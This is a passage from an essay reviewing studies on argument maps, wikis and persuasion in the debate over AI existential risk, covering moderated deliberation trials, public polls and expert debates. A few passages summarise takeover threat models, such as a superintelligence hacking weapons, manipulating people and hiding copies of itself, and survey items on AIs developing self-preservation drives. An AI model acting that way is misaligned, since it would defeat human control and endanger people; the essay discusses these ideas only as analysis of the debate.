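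The users covered the topic quickly and thoroughly, but they needed a lot of help from moderators, who rejected off-topic posts and helped decide where the others belonged. Users also talked a good deal outside the map. Gürkan and colleagues suggest this may be because the map's format got in the way of ordinary conversation. Everyone worked on the same map, so the test couldn't show whether a forum would have done as well.

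*From shouting matches to argument maps*, by Klein, Spada and Paulson, describes a 2012 test that compared the Deliberatorium with a forum. The researchers randomly assigned 640 volunteers from Italy's Democratic Party to four groups of 160, balanced for characteristics such as age, education and position in the party. Two groups used the forum and two used the Deliberatorium. For three weeks, they discussed which electoral law Italy should adopt, what else people should ask about the electoral system, and which topics to take up later.

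Deliberatorium users had to put each idea in a separate post and choose its place on the map. The post stayed "pending" until a moderator checked it. Moderators could move a post or relabel an argument against an idea that appeared as one in favour, but they were told not to get involved in the content. They told the author about each change, and the author could reject it. This right to reject changes is unusual on a moderated site and gives a critic some protection against bad editing.

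In all, 304 people completed the discussion, half in each condition. The forum produced 290 ideas and the map 78, but the map had more than twice as many arguments per idea. Map users also rated one another's posts more often and wrote fewer arguments in support of their own ideas.

The drop from the forum's 290 ideas to the map's 78 might worry a critic. Part of it is presumably repetition, because the map was meant to show each idea only once. But some people may also have had an idea and given up when they had to isolate it, find its place and wait for approval. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to check which distinct ideas from the forum never reached the map.

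Forum users were happier with their platform and felt they understood one another better, although only 95 people completed the final survey. Map users still logged in 3.9 times each on average, compared with 4.7 for forum users, and retention didn't differ significantly between the two groups.

The map's moderators worked 42 hours and the forum's worked 3, or about 17 minutes and one minute respectively for each person who completed the discussion. Most of the extra work on the map came in the first week, while users were still learning. However, turning the forum discussion into a map afterwards, so that the researchers could compare the two, took another 160 hours. The forum had more material to sort, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a project that wants a map could save a good deal of work by having critics place their own objections on it.

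Moderators can also bias a debate. Klein and colleagues told their moderators to be strictly neutral and gave users a way to complain. Nobody complained, but the researchers still couldn't be sure that the moderators' opinions had no influence. The users also all belonged to one party and probably shared many views, whereas a map of AI risk would have to work for people who disagree about whether the subject deserves attention.

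A later randomised test by Klein compared the tone of posts in a forum and an argument map. Two groups of over 400 people, nearly all in the UK, discussed eight newspaper articles. Google software scored each post's toxicity from 0 to 1, where toxic means rude or unreasonable enough to drive others away. The average was 0.19 for the forum's 915 posts and 0.14 for the map's 812. Posts that scored above 0.3 were twice as common in the forum.

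Klein's explanation is that forum users have to compete for attention as new posts pile up, and one way to win is to be more extreme than everyone else. On a map, each point keeps its place whether or not it attracts attention. Neither group had moderators, so the difference can't be due to moderators deleting rude posts. The software handles sarcasm poorly, though, and scored a sneer about a "quote unquote expert" only 4 out of 100. Critics may also stay because the tone is civil and still not get an answer.

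### Who chooses the objections?

People who take AI risk seriously run most of the resources on alignment, so they usually choose which objections to include and how to word them. When readers vote, many of them share the editors' views. This can cause bias even when the editors are honest, because someone who already accepts an argument will more easily remember the objections she knows how to answer.

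The commenter who brought up language models suspected that AI Impacts hadn't been talking to good critics. Some objections the commenter knew of seemed stronger than the arguments for risk, but the commenter found this hard to judge from inside a community devoted to promoting those arguments. Other members who vote on pages presumably have the same difficulty.

Wording can also exclude critics before they get to object. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, made this complaint about a survey by AI Impacts, and it applies equally well to a wiki. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that 2,778 AI researchers answered the survey, and that half of them put the chance of AI causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 5% or more. Dietterich was one of about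 20,000 people AI Impacts invited, but he declined after reading the questions.

He thought many of the survey's questions were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer". For some, respondents had to assume that people will eventually build a machine that outperforms humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He argued that almost any answers to such questions could support alarming conclusions. He would have preferred a careful analysis of each risk and policies to reduce it. Another researcher, Tim van Erven, took part in the survey and later regretted it, partly because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

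Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. Some critics also suspected bias because AI Impacts had received part of its funding from organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly focused on AI risk. Grace answered that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think.

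Her writing is good evidence that someone who works on AI risk can present the other side seriously. Her version of the corporations objection, for example, is much stronger than the one line on AI Impacts' list. But her reply doesn't deal with Dietterich's complaint about the assumption. It is fine to ask people to assume something, as Carlsmith did in his six premises, as long as readers see the assumption next to the answer and sceptics have somewhere to dispute it. They can do that at Carlsmith's first premise, which covers whether the relevant AI will be feasible by 2070. Dietterich objected by refusing to take part, so his objection doesn't show up in the percentages. A map that begins with "once AI surpasses humans" has the same problem unless it includes a box for people who doubt that this will happen.

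### Rebuilding the sceptics' arguments

Critics' own writing may explain part of the imbalance. Swoboda and colleagues found extensive criticism of the AI-risk case in the media but hardly any scholarly work that develops a sceptical position rigorously. They name Müller and Cannon's paper as an exception. Swoboda and colleagues' own article, published in *Ethics and Information Technology* in November 2025, sets out three sceptical arguments with numbered premises and evaluates them.

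For the distraction argument, they ask whether each supposed effect of talk about existential risk occurs, whether such talk causes it, and whether it draws attention away from present harms. For example, investment in generative AI did rise nearly eightfold after 2022, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. They accept that some distraction could occur but deny that critics have shown it to be significant.

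What they call the argument from human frailty runs roughly as follows:

1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human failings, such as recklessness, ignorance or malice.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing those failings.
3. There are good reasons to reduce them anyway.
4. If all this is true, there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superhuman AI takes over.

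The conclusion is that there is indeed little need. Swoboda and colleagues challenge the fourth premise by arguing that people may have to study takeover scenarios to find out which failings matter. Their more interesting objection, to the first premise, is that several groups of researchers might each act sensibly and still produce results that are dangerous in combination. A sceptic can either admit that this risk doesn't depend on a human failing or count the lack of coordination as one. But if every harm from technology counts as a human failing, the premise is trivial and gives no guidance on what to do.

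The third argument is that humanity would pass several checkpoints before a superintelligent AI could destroy it. People would have to build the system, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it access weapons of mass destruction, and fail to switch it off. People could intervene at each checkpoint, so they can prevent the catastrophe.

Swoboda and colleagues answer that anyone relying on the later checkpoints underestimates a superintelligence, which could hack into weapons systems, manipulate people and hide copies of itself. They consider the decision whether to build it a more promising checkpoint, but doubt that people would recognise a dangerous system in time or agree not to build it. They point out that no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, proposed in 2023.

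That last point doesn't quite answer the argument as they worded it. The argument's conclusion is that people *can* prevent a catastrophe by making appropriate decisions, while the failed pause is evidence that they *won't*. Steven Pinker, one of the critics they quote, advised people simply not to build a doomsday computer. He could accept everything they write about competition between companies and still think his advice correct. If he also meant that people are likely to follow it, the argument needs that as another premise, and the failed pause is evidence against it. An editor could settle this by asking him which he meant.

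The paper concludes that all three arguments fall short. One of its seven authors, Risto Uuk, is at the Future of Life Institute. Readers should know about such affiliations when people on one side of a debate word the other side's case, though this one doesn't show that the reasoning is wrong. Swoboda and colleagues admit that their versions of the arguments may miss nuances of individual critics' positions, and they invite other academics to challenge or refine these versions.

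### The case for a clear target

Editors who believe in AI risk have a good defence in that clear wording helps their critics most. Supporters already know roughly what they mean, but a critic has to find a definite claim before attacking it. Barnett gave up looking for a text to rebut because the case for AI risk kept changing from one text to the next. An editor who numbered the premises would have helped him more than one who wrote a vague summary, even if the first was biased and the second fair-minded.

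This can also work in the other direction, as with the argument from human frailty. A sceptic who reads the objection to premise 1 can change the premise to say that human failings contribute to *most* of the existential risk from AI. This version can't be refuted by a single counterexample, but it supports only a weaker conclusion, such as that takeover scenarios deserve a smaller share of the money. A remark in a newspaper interview would be much harder to repair in this way.

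The defence is less convincing for the objections. If an editor words a weak objection very clearly, readers may conclude that critics have nothing better. An editor who relies on this defence should therefore state the premises as precisely as possible and let critics write their own objections, or at least approve the wording.

### Four questions to ask of any page

A reader can check how a page treats critics in a few minutes:

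1. **Who chose the objections?** The page should say whether they came from critics, from interviews or from the editors, which AI Impacts' list doesn't.
2. **Would someone who holds the view accept the wording?** A note that a critic has approved it is the best evidence. A quotation with a link is nearly as good, because readers can compare the two.
3. **Do replies and concessions have dates?** In 2016 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked whether humans wouldn't notice an AI trying to wipe them out and turn off the computers. Swoboda and colleagues quote him and add in a footnote that by 2023 he thought AI did pose an existential risk, mainly through misuse. Without the dates, a reader could easily take the older remark for his current view.
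4. **Does the page mark objections that nobody has answered?** On AI Impacts' long page, a reader can't tell whether anyone has tried to answer the corporations objection. "No reply found as of October 2026" would be more useful, and a reader who knew of Arbital's answer could then send it in.

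## How do readers respond to arguments and objections?

Even when a page shows which objections have answers, readers still have to understand the argument and decide whether to believe it. Researchers have measured understanding mostly in students who made or read argument maps on subjects other than AI risk. They have measured belief about AI risk in people who read one short argument, read one essay or went to a talk. None of these studies included readers of a whole map or wiki on alignment.

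### Learning by making maps

The largest gains in understanding come from courses in which students spend a term turning texts into argument maps. In *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills*, Van Gelder (2015) pooled 26 studies of such courses in Australia, Europe and the United States. Each study tested students' critical thinking before and after one semester. To combine results from different tests, he divided the average gain in each study by the spread of students' scores. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The average was about 0.7 across all the studies and 0.85 for the fifteen courses in which mapping was the main activity.

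These figures need some discounting, because van Gelder described the analysis as work in progress, many of the studies were unpublished, and some came from his own project, which had developed its own mapping software. The students would also have improved a little without any maps. To estimate how much, he used other meta-analyses, which put the gain from a semester at college at about 0.11 and the effect of college critical thinking courses of all kinds at 0.34. Clearing House Unterricht (2023), a German service that summarises education research, reports a similar 0.30 for teaching critical thinking to people of all ages. The gains from mapping courses are well above these, but the comparison is fair only if the students, teachers and tests were otherwise similar. A large randomised trial would be better evidence, but van Gelder wrote that nobody had run one.

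*Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) compared 105 first-year Princeton students who took a 12-week seminar between 2013 and 2017 with 56 students who took the normal Princeton curriculum. In classes of fifteen, the seminar students worked in twos and threes to map excerpts from professional philosophy, such as Judith Jarvis Thomson's defence of abortion. They also spent about five and a half hours a week on mapping exercises, and instructors commented on their work each week. For the comparison group, Cullen and colleagues mainly sought people who had wanted to take the seminar but hadn't got a place.

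Both groups answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, at the start and end of the semester. Seminar students got 2.6 more questions right the second time, and the comparison group got 0.5 more. The effect size was 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 1.04), which means the average seminar student improved more than roughly three quarters of the comparison group did. The seminar students had started about 1.5 questions behind, so they had more room to improve. Adjusting for this reduces their advantage from 2.1 questions to 1.5.

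A smaller test is more relevant to editors of an alignment map. Fifteen seminar students and 44 students from an introductory lecture course wrote essays about the same readings, and a grader scored the essays without knowing who had written them. The seminar students presented the arguments more accurately and understood them better. The overall effect size was 0.87, though with so few essays the true figure could plausibly be from 0.26 to 1.48.

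The comparison students had no training in analysing arguments, with or without diagrams, so Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how much of the improvement came from the maps. Students who spent the same hours outlining the same texts in prose, with the same instructors commenting on their work, might have done equally well. The size of the effect also depends on the test. Earlier mapping studies often used the California Critical Thinking Skills Test. In studies that gave students both that test and LSAT questions, the effect was only a third as large on the LSAT questions.

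Most of the other research is weaker. *Charting the field* (2025) reviews 45 studies of argument mapping in higher education. Thirty-four were quasi-experiments, which compare groups without randomly assigning people to them, and 26 had fewer than 50 participants.

Making argument maps for a term, with good feedback, probably improves people's reasoning. For an alignment wiki, this mostly benefits the people who build it. Critics get a little of the same practice when they have to find the premise their objection applies to, but visitors who look at the finished page for ten minutes don't.

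### Reading a finished map

In *The evaluation of argument mapping as a learning tool*, the University of Galway psychologists Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2010) tested people who read argument maps but didn't make them. They took their first subject from Horn's maps of the debate on whether computers can think, and gave 400 undergraduates ten minutes to study the arguments as a colour map, a black-and-white map or ordinary text. The students who read maps remembered more of the arguments than those who read text, but didn't understand them any better.

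*An examination of the effects of argument mapping on students' memory* (Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart, 2013) reports three more experiments by the same team. In the memory test, students saw statements from the study material, each followed by "because" or "but", and had to supply the missing reason or objection. In the first experiment, 131 students studied 30 statements from the computer debate. Among those who worked in a lecture hall, map readers scored 8.0 out of 28 and text readers 5.8. In the comprehension test, students judged whether each of twelve statements supported or opposed the claim that computers can think, so guessing would give a score of 6. Map readers averaged about 6.6 and text readers a little over 7, and the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups scored so close to chance that the test could hardly have detected any benefit from maps.

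In the second experiment, 286 students had fifteen minutes to study arguments about whether aggression has biological causes. When the material had 30 statements, map readers averaged 10.8 out of 24 and text readers 7.8. With 50 statements, scores were lower and the gap was smaller; map readers averaged 6.5 and text readers 5.3. A week later, 199 of the students took another test. Map readers still scored slightly higher on average, but the difference could have been due to chance.

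In the third experiment, 136 students read a text and then worked on it actively by filling in the blank boxes of a half-finished map, filling in the blank lines of an outline, or taking notes as they normally would. The mapping group scored 9.4, the outlining group 7.8 and the note-taking group 4.8. The mapping and outlining groups didn't differ significantly, and Dwyer and colleagues concluded that arranging statements in a hierarchy probably matters more than boxes and arrows. A wiki page that indents each objection under the relevant premise may therefore work about as well as a diagram, and it is much easier to edit.

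The results for 50 statements are less encouraging, since Horn's full set of maps is many times that size. An editor with a large map should probably show readers one small region at a time.

Memory is also an odd thing to test if the aim is to improve a wiki, because readers can open the page again. A more useful test would let people keep the map in front of them. In 2018 Cullen and colleagues were running similar laboratory experiments, in which participants answered questions about the logical structure of short arguments while looking at either diagrams or the same information in words.

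### A poll with and without counterarguments

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* is the best-known attempt to see how the public reacts to a list of AI-risk arguments. It describes an informal 2024 poll of about 570 Americans in four rounds, with 500 people in the main one. Each person gave a P(doom), read one argument from AI Impacts' list, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their P(doom) again.

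In the first round, counterarguments appeared under each argument. Twenty-one people lowered their P(doom), seven raised it and twelve didn't change it. Many of those who lowered it said they found the argument fairly compelling, which puzzled AI Impacts. The team suspected that the counterarguments had caused the drop and removed them from two later rounds. P(doom) rose overall in those rounds. In the main round, 20% of people raised their figure, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points.

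The fall in the first round is hard to explain by chance alone. If people were equally likely to move up or down, a split as uneven as 21 to 7 would occur in about one poll in 80. The main round's split was roughly 100 to 75, and one that uneven would occur in about one poll in 15. So the evidence that the arguments raised people's P(doom) is weaker than the evidence that arguments with counterarguments lowered it.

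It is less certain that the counterarguments caused the difference between the rounds. AI Impacts changed the poll from one round to the next and didn't randomly assign people to see counterarguments or not. Something else may also have changed, because 70% of people in the first round gave a new figure and only 35% did in the main round. One possibility is the way people entered their answers. AI Impacts tried a text box, a slider and buttons for ranges such as 5–25%. People who used the slider changed their figures much more in both directions, perhaps because it is hard to select the same number twice. People who used the buttons also gave lower figures before they had read anything.

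The poll had a control, a paragraph arguing that AI might contribute substantially to music production. AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity. It ranked third from the bottom for raising P(doom) but third from the top for being compelling. Either many participants weren't reading carefully or a rating of 3 out of 5 doesn't mean much. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and lowered their P(doom) from 26% to zero.

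An editor also can't use the poll to tell which arguments are best. If AI Impacts divided the main round evenly, only about 45 people read each argument, and two or three different answers could change the ranking. The argument from expert opinion, for example, came last, although campaigners often use it. A commenter suggested that it did badly because it includes experts' estimates of about a 5% chance of extinction. The average participant had started at 24%, so the argument may have lowered people's estimates towards the experts' figure.

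AI Impacts called the poll "small and scrappy" and published the data for others to check. The poll is most useful as a warning that anyone who reports that an argument "raised P(doom) by a point" should also report how much readers' estimates changed after an irrelevant paragraph.

### Answered and unanswered objections

Psychologists have studied for decades whether advocates should mention the other side's objections. They call a message one-sided if it gives only the advocate's case and two-sided if it includes objections. The results looked inconsistent for a long time, but reviewers resolved much of the inconsistency by separating messages that answer the objections from messages that only mention them. *Meta-analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one-sided and two-sided messages* found that messages that answer objections are the most persuasive, followed by one-sided messages, then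 messages that leave objections unanswered. *Testing a model of message sidedness*, an experiment with 17 different messages, found the same order.

Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 review is the largest, covering 107 studies and 20,111 participants according to PsyBlog's *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive*. O'Keefe found the same order for subjects other than advertising: messages that answered objections were the most persuasive, followed by one-sided messages, then messages that left objections unanswered. People also found messages that answered objections more credible than one-sided ones, and messages that left them unanswered about as credible as one-sided ones.

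AI Impacts' first round fits this pattern because it used the least persuasive of the three formats. Readers may have treated an objection without a reply as unanswerable, as Dung's method does.

The research on two-sided messages doesn't fully explain the result, though. These studies compare one version of a message with another, so they predict that unanswered objections will make an argument raise P(doom) *less*, not that P(doom) will fall. One explanation for the fall is that participants had expected a better argument. Suppose a woman has heard that experts worry about AI but has never heard why. She thinks their case is equally likely to be strong or weak, and would put the risk at 40% if it is strong and 8% if it is weak, so her P(doom) is 24%. She then reads an argument with three objections and no replies, and becomes 75% sure that the case is weak. Her P(doom) drops to 16%, though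 she can still honestly say that the argument was fairly compelling. Her reasoning is sound, provided that the page showed her the best available case.

The reversal is also suspiciously large. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices a writer might face, such as whether to tell a story or whether to include the other side. The typical difference between two versions of a message was a correlation of about 0.10, or an effect size of about 0.2. If we count only whether each participant in AI Impacts' poll moved up, moved down or stayed put, the difference between the first round and the main one is about three times as large. Chance, or some other change between the rounds, probably accounts for part of it.

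O'Keefe and Hoeken also calculated prediction intervals, which estimate the range of results to expect from the next similar study. These intervals typically included zero, even for particular kinds of audience or subject, so the version that works better on average will sometimes do worse. They claimed only that two reasonable versions of a message tend to persuade people about equally, not that messages fail to persuade. An editor who adds a reply under each objection shouldn't count on any particular change in readers' beliefs.

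### Essays, a talk and polite participants

Longer texts seem to shift beliefs about AI a little. In 2016 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, asked roughly 3,000 readers of his blog to read an essay and rate their concern about AI risk from 1 to 10 (*AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, Slate Star Codex). He used the last digit of each reader's birth date to assign one of four essays about AI risk or a control essay by the physicist Sean Carroll on whether we live in a simulation.

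Concern rose by about half a point on average. The AI essays differed significantly in effect from the control but not from one another, even though one was a long popular introduction and another was a draft FAQ by Alexander that answered common objections one by one. Several commenters preferred the FAQ and were surprised that it hadn't won. The result is roughly what one would expect from O'Keefe and Hoeken.

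Alexander also asked about individual steps in the argument. Readers became slightly more inclined to think that a superintelligent AI would turn hostile (from 6.4 to 6.8) and that it would defeat humanity if it did (from 6.8 to 7.1). They were least convinced that human-level AI would become superintelligent within a year (from 4.8 to 5.2). The editor of a map can learn more from questions like these than from a single question about concern, because the answers show which premise readers doubt. But the answers rose on almost every step, whichever essay people had read. Alexander suggested that readers who became more worried in general may have raised all their answers.

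A month later, about two thirds of the increase remained. One commenter counted 3,627 people in the first survey and 2,347 in the second, and asked whether the sceptics had dropped out. Alexander answered that he had measured the increase by comparing answers given on the same day, so later dropouts couldn't have caused it. He was right about that, but dropouts could still have affected his estimate of how much of the increase lasted.

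Another commenter thought that some readers were just being polite. After reading an essay that somebody obviously hopes will convince them, people may say "yeah I guess" instead of "I dunno maybe", especially if they like the person who asked. Alexander had asked only half of the readers for a rating beforehand, so that the rest would have no earlier number to raise, and the two halves gave similar results. The commenter replied that this didn't help, because a polite reader can be generous without having given an earlier answer. The control essay doesn't help much either, because it wasn't about AI, so polite readers had no reason to report more concern after reading it. AI Impacts' paragraph about music is a better control for politeness, because participants were told that it was an argument for AI risk.

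The objection applies more strongly to a study at Harvard in March 2026. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote both the book and the study, was the speaker. He talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end.

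About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed both surveys. On average they put the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 50.5% before the event and 56.9% after it, assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. Twenty-nine people raised their answer, six lowered it and 54 didn't change it. The increases were larger among people who knew less about the subject:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised | Lowered | Average change (percentage points) |
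|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing about the arguments before. The figure for experts reflects two people who lowered their answers. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have paid more attention to Kestin's objection that language models learn from human writing and so may be better placed to understand human goals. Two people are too few to tell whether this explanation is right.

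Newcomers may have moved more because they had more to learn, but they may also have been more anxious to agree with the speaker. The study can't separate these explanations because it had no comparison group, such as people who heard a talk by a sceptic or a talk on another subject. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt social pressure, which anonymous answers reduce but can't eliminate. Alexander's experiment gives only slight support for a difference between newcomers and others. Readers with little familiarity became 0.8 points more concerned, compared with 0.5 for all readers, and he didn't think the gap meant much.

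The Harvard audience also became more confident in their estimates, newcomers most of all. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs and weren't simply confused. But an hour with a persuasive author could make people more confident whether or not he was right. Nobody asked the audience to restate the argument or name the best objection to it.

### Should a fair page change people's minds?

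A reader of AI Impacts' post found it embarrassing that adding counterarguments reversed the result, and proposed following each counterargument with a response, both in later surveys and on the wiki. This would help readers by showing them how defenders respond. It would also make the wiki more persuasive. According to research on two-sided messages, raising objections without answering them is the least persuasive format, and raising and answering them is the most persuasive. By the same research, a sceptics' wiki that listed the arguments for AI risk and answered each one would also be more persuasive, so both wikis could succeed in persuading their readers while moving them in opposite directions.

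A change in belief therefore partly reflects which side wrote last. An editor can reduce the advantage of writing last by inviting the critic to respond to the reply and by labelling unanswered points the same way whichever side they favour. The labels should also distinguish "nobody has looked for a reply" from "we asked three researchers and none had one", since readers have good reason to lower their P(doom) more after the second. No study has tested whether readers notice such labels.

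Spelling out an argument can be worthwhile even if it doesn't make the argument more persuasive. O'Keefe points out in *Justification explicitness and persuasive effect* that explicit argument is desirable because it exposes a view to critical scrutiny.

Answering objections can also go wrong when a writer guesses at them. One essay in Alexander's experiment told readers they were probably thinking that a superintelligent machine would realise making paperclips was a stupid goal. A woman who had grown up on science fiction wasn't thinking that, felt patronised and stopped reading. The essay's author, Lyle Cantor, explained that he had expected most newcomers to have that objection, and he may well have been right. An essay writer has to choose one imaginary reader, but a wiki can list the objection under the premise so that readers who hold it can click on it.

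A fairer test of a page would measure whether readers respond to the quality of the argument. An experimenter could randomly assign people to read the argument alone, with objections, or with objections and replies. Half of each group would get a version with a deliberate flaw, such as a conclusion that doesn't follow from the premises. If the page is good, the flawed version should change readers' views much less than the sound one, and readers should be able to say what is wrong with it. AI Impacts' music paragraph is an extreme example of a flawed version, and readers gave it one of the higher ratings.

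Such an experiment would need more people than AI Impacts' poll had. It would need about 400 readers for each of the six versions, or 2,400 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the typical one in O'Keefe and Hoeken's review.

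## Do these resources change researchers' views?

No known study has randomly assigned AI researchers to read an argument map or wiki and then measured whether their views changed. AI Impacts polled the American public, and Scott Alexander surveyed readers of his blog, but AI researchers may respond differently. They can spot technical mistakes laypeople would miss, and some might have to rethink their careers if the arguments were right. The nearest evidence on specialists comes from a survey that included a five-minute reading, from a two-month debate, and from a set of interviews.

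### Four short readings

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) came closest to such a trial. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. Respondents rated how well they knew various concepts and how far they agreed with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Field had based the statements on 42 of Vael Gates's interviews, so they covered objections that AI researchers had raised.

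Each participant then read one of four passages, chosen at random, and rated the nine statements again. One passage was a short essay on alignment by Stuart Russell, who had debated LeCun on Facebook. Another was Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning mostly about technologies other than AI. The third came from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future. The fourth, included for comparison, was a WIRED news story about AI that didn't mention existential risk.

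After the reading, participants were slightly less inclined to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, and slightly more inclined to think that technical researchers should worry about them. Neither change was statistically significant, and the four passages had similar effects. Participants found Russell's essay the most convincing.

Field took this as a sign that experts hold settled worldviews and may be defensive about them, but the survey was too small to show that. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. Comparing the final answers of two groups that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the effect size is at least about 0.84, which is a full point on the five-point scale for the statement about overstated risks. Taking people's first answers into account would make the comparison more sensitive, but probably not enough to detect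 an effect of 0.2, the typical difference between two versions of a message. The survey suggests that a short reading doesn't transform experts' views, but it can't distinguish a small effect from none.

The comparison passage wasn't ideal either, because its headline was about blocking the malicious use of AI, which could have made some readers more worried and reassured others. Also, 24 people dropped out. If Aschenbrenner's readers quit in irritation more often than WIRED's did, the ones who stayed would make his passage look more persuasive than it was.

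The written comments may be more useful to a map's editor than the ratings. When Field asked what was implausible about the reading, one expert said it offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Two others objected to extrapolating from past trends. An editor could attach that objection to the premise that AI will keep improving at its recent rate, and look for a reply.

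### Does knowing the concepts make experts worry?

Experts who knew more about AI safety tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Experts more familiar with instrumental convergence were also less inclined to believe that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was weak, at −0.23, with one answer accounting for about 5% of the variation in the other.

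Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. If so, a good wiki could change many minds. But familiarity and concern would also be correlated if people who were already worried read about the subject, or if people who thought powerful AI was far away saw no reason to.

A few safety researchers alone could also produce most of the correlation. They made up about 9% of the sample, and their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.6 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for academics. Suppose they averaged 3.5 on Field's familiarity scale, which runs from 0 to 4, while everyone else averaged 1.1, and the standard deviation was 1.3. The gap between the two groups would then give a correlation of about −0.22, even if familiarity and concern were unrelated among everyone else. I have guessed the familiarity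 figures, but they show how little we can infer from the overall correlation about an ordinary machine-learning researcher.

A person can also accept an idea without knowing its name. About half of the experts (51%) agreed that advanced AIs will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Yet 63% had either never heard of instrumental convergence or only heard of it, so at least 14% accepted much of the idea while knowing little or nothing about the term. A page explaining the term would teach these experts the vocabulary and perhaps some better arguments, but it wouldn't change their conclusion.

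Field's abstract and discussion wrongly give 21% as the share of experts who had heard of instrumental convergence. In the results, 21% is the share who knew the concept well or fairly well. About 16% knew a little about it, and the other 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. At least 37% had therefore heard of it, and the true figure is probably higher because the 63% includes people who had only heard of it.

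Readers of a wiki page based on the abstract would see that four in five experts had never come across one of the main ideas in the debate, and might conclude that most researchers only need an introduction to it. The results support the weaker claim that most researchers know little about the idea. An editor should avoid this kind of error by taking figures from the results and including the answer options that people chose from.

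### Eighty hours of argument

Five minutes may be too short to change an expert's mind. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice given people much longer. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity, according to a post Hadshar wrote with the institute. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%.

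Several people thought the tournament hadn't been a fair test. Scott Alexander suspected many participants had never encountered the arguments about AI and extinction. He doubted even a smart person could absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Others said participation had declined, or that too few of the experts knew much about machine learning.

The institute's 2023 project, in which eleven worried participants and eleven sceptics looked for cruxes, was partly a response to these complaints. It was published in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the worried participants 31. The institute asked the sceptics to read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky and other material recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation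 that paid for the project. Most of the sceptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. Moderators sat in on about 35 one-hour calls between members of the two groups.

The groups were still far apart at the end. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, but their average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so it isn't clear which way they moved as a group. Excluding one sceptic who corrected a typing error, five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%. Six people in that group lowered their estimates and nobody raised one.

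The debate may not have caused the worried group's five-point drop. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to pay attention to AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues asked the six people why they had changed their estimates, and three cited the policy response. One of those three, who went from 60% to 30%, mentioned a public statement signed by many leading figures in AI. A fourth person had learned more about how often other species went extinct after humans arose. A fifth had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that falls short of one, and the sixth gave no reason. The study had no comparison group of worried people who skipped the debate, and the worried group's estimates might have fallen about as much without it.

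The choice of participants also limits what we can learn about AI researchers. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, and only two were experts in a relevant field. The institute recruited all eleven from people who had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the 2022 tournament. Anyone the tournament had persuaded to give a higher estimate was ineligible, so the project tested a second round of argument on people who had remained sceptical after the first. Researchers who were new to the arguments might have changed their views more.

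### Why the gap remained

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main cause of the disagreement. At the end of the project, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and each group described the other's views much as the other group did. The sceptics knew that their opponents were worried about instrumental convergence, fast progress and companies with little reason to be careful. The worried participants knew that sceptics thought it would be very hard to kill everyone. The institute made this comparison itself and acknowledged that a deeper kind of understanding might take longer. Still, although each group could restate the other's case, their final median estimates differed by a factor of more than 150.

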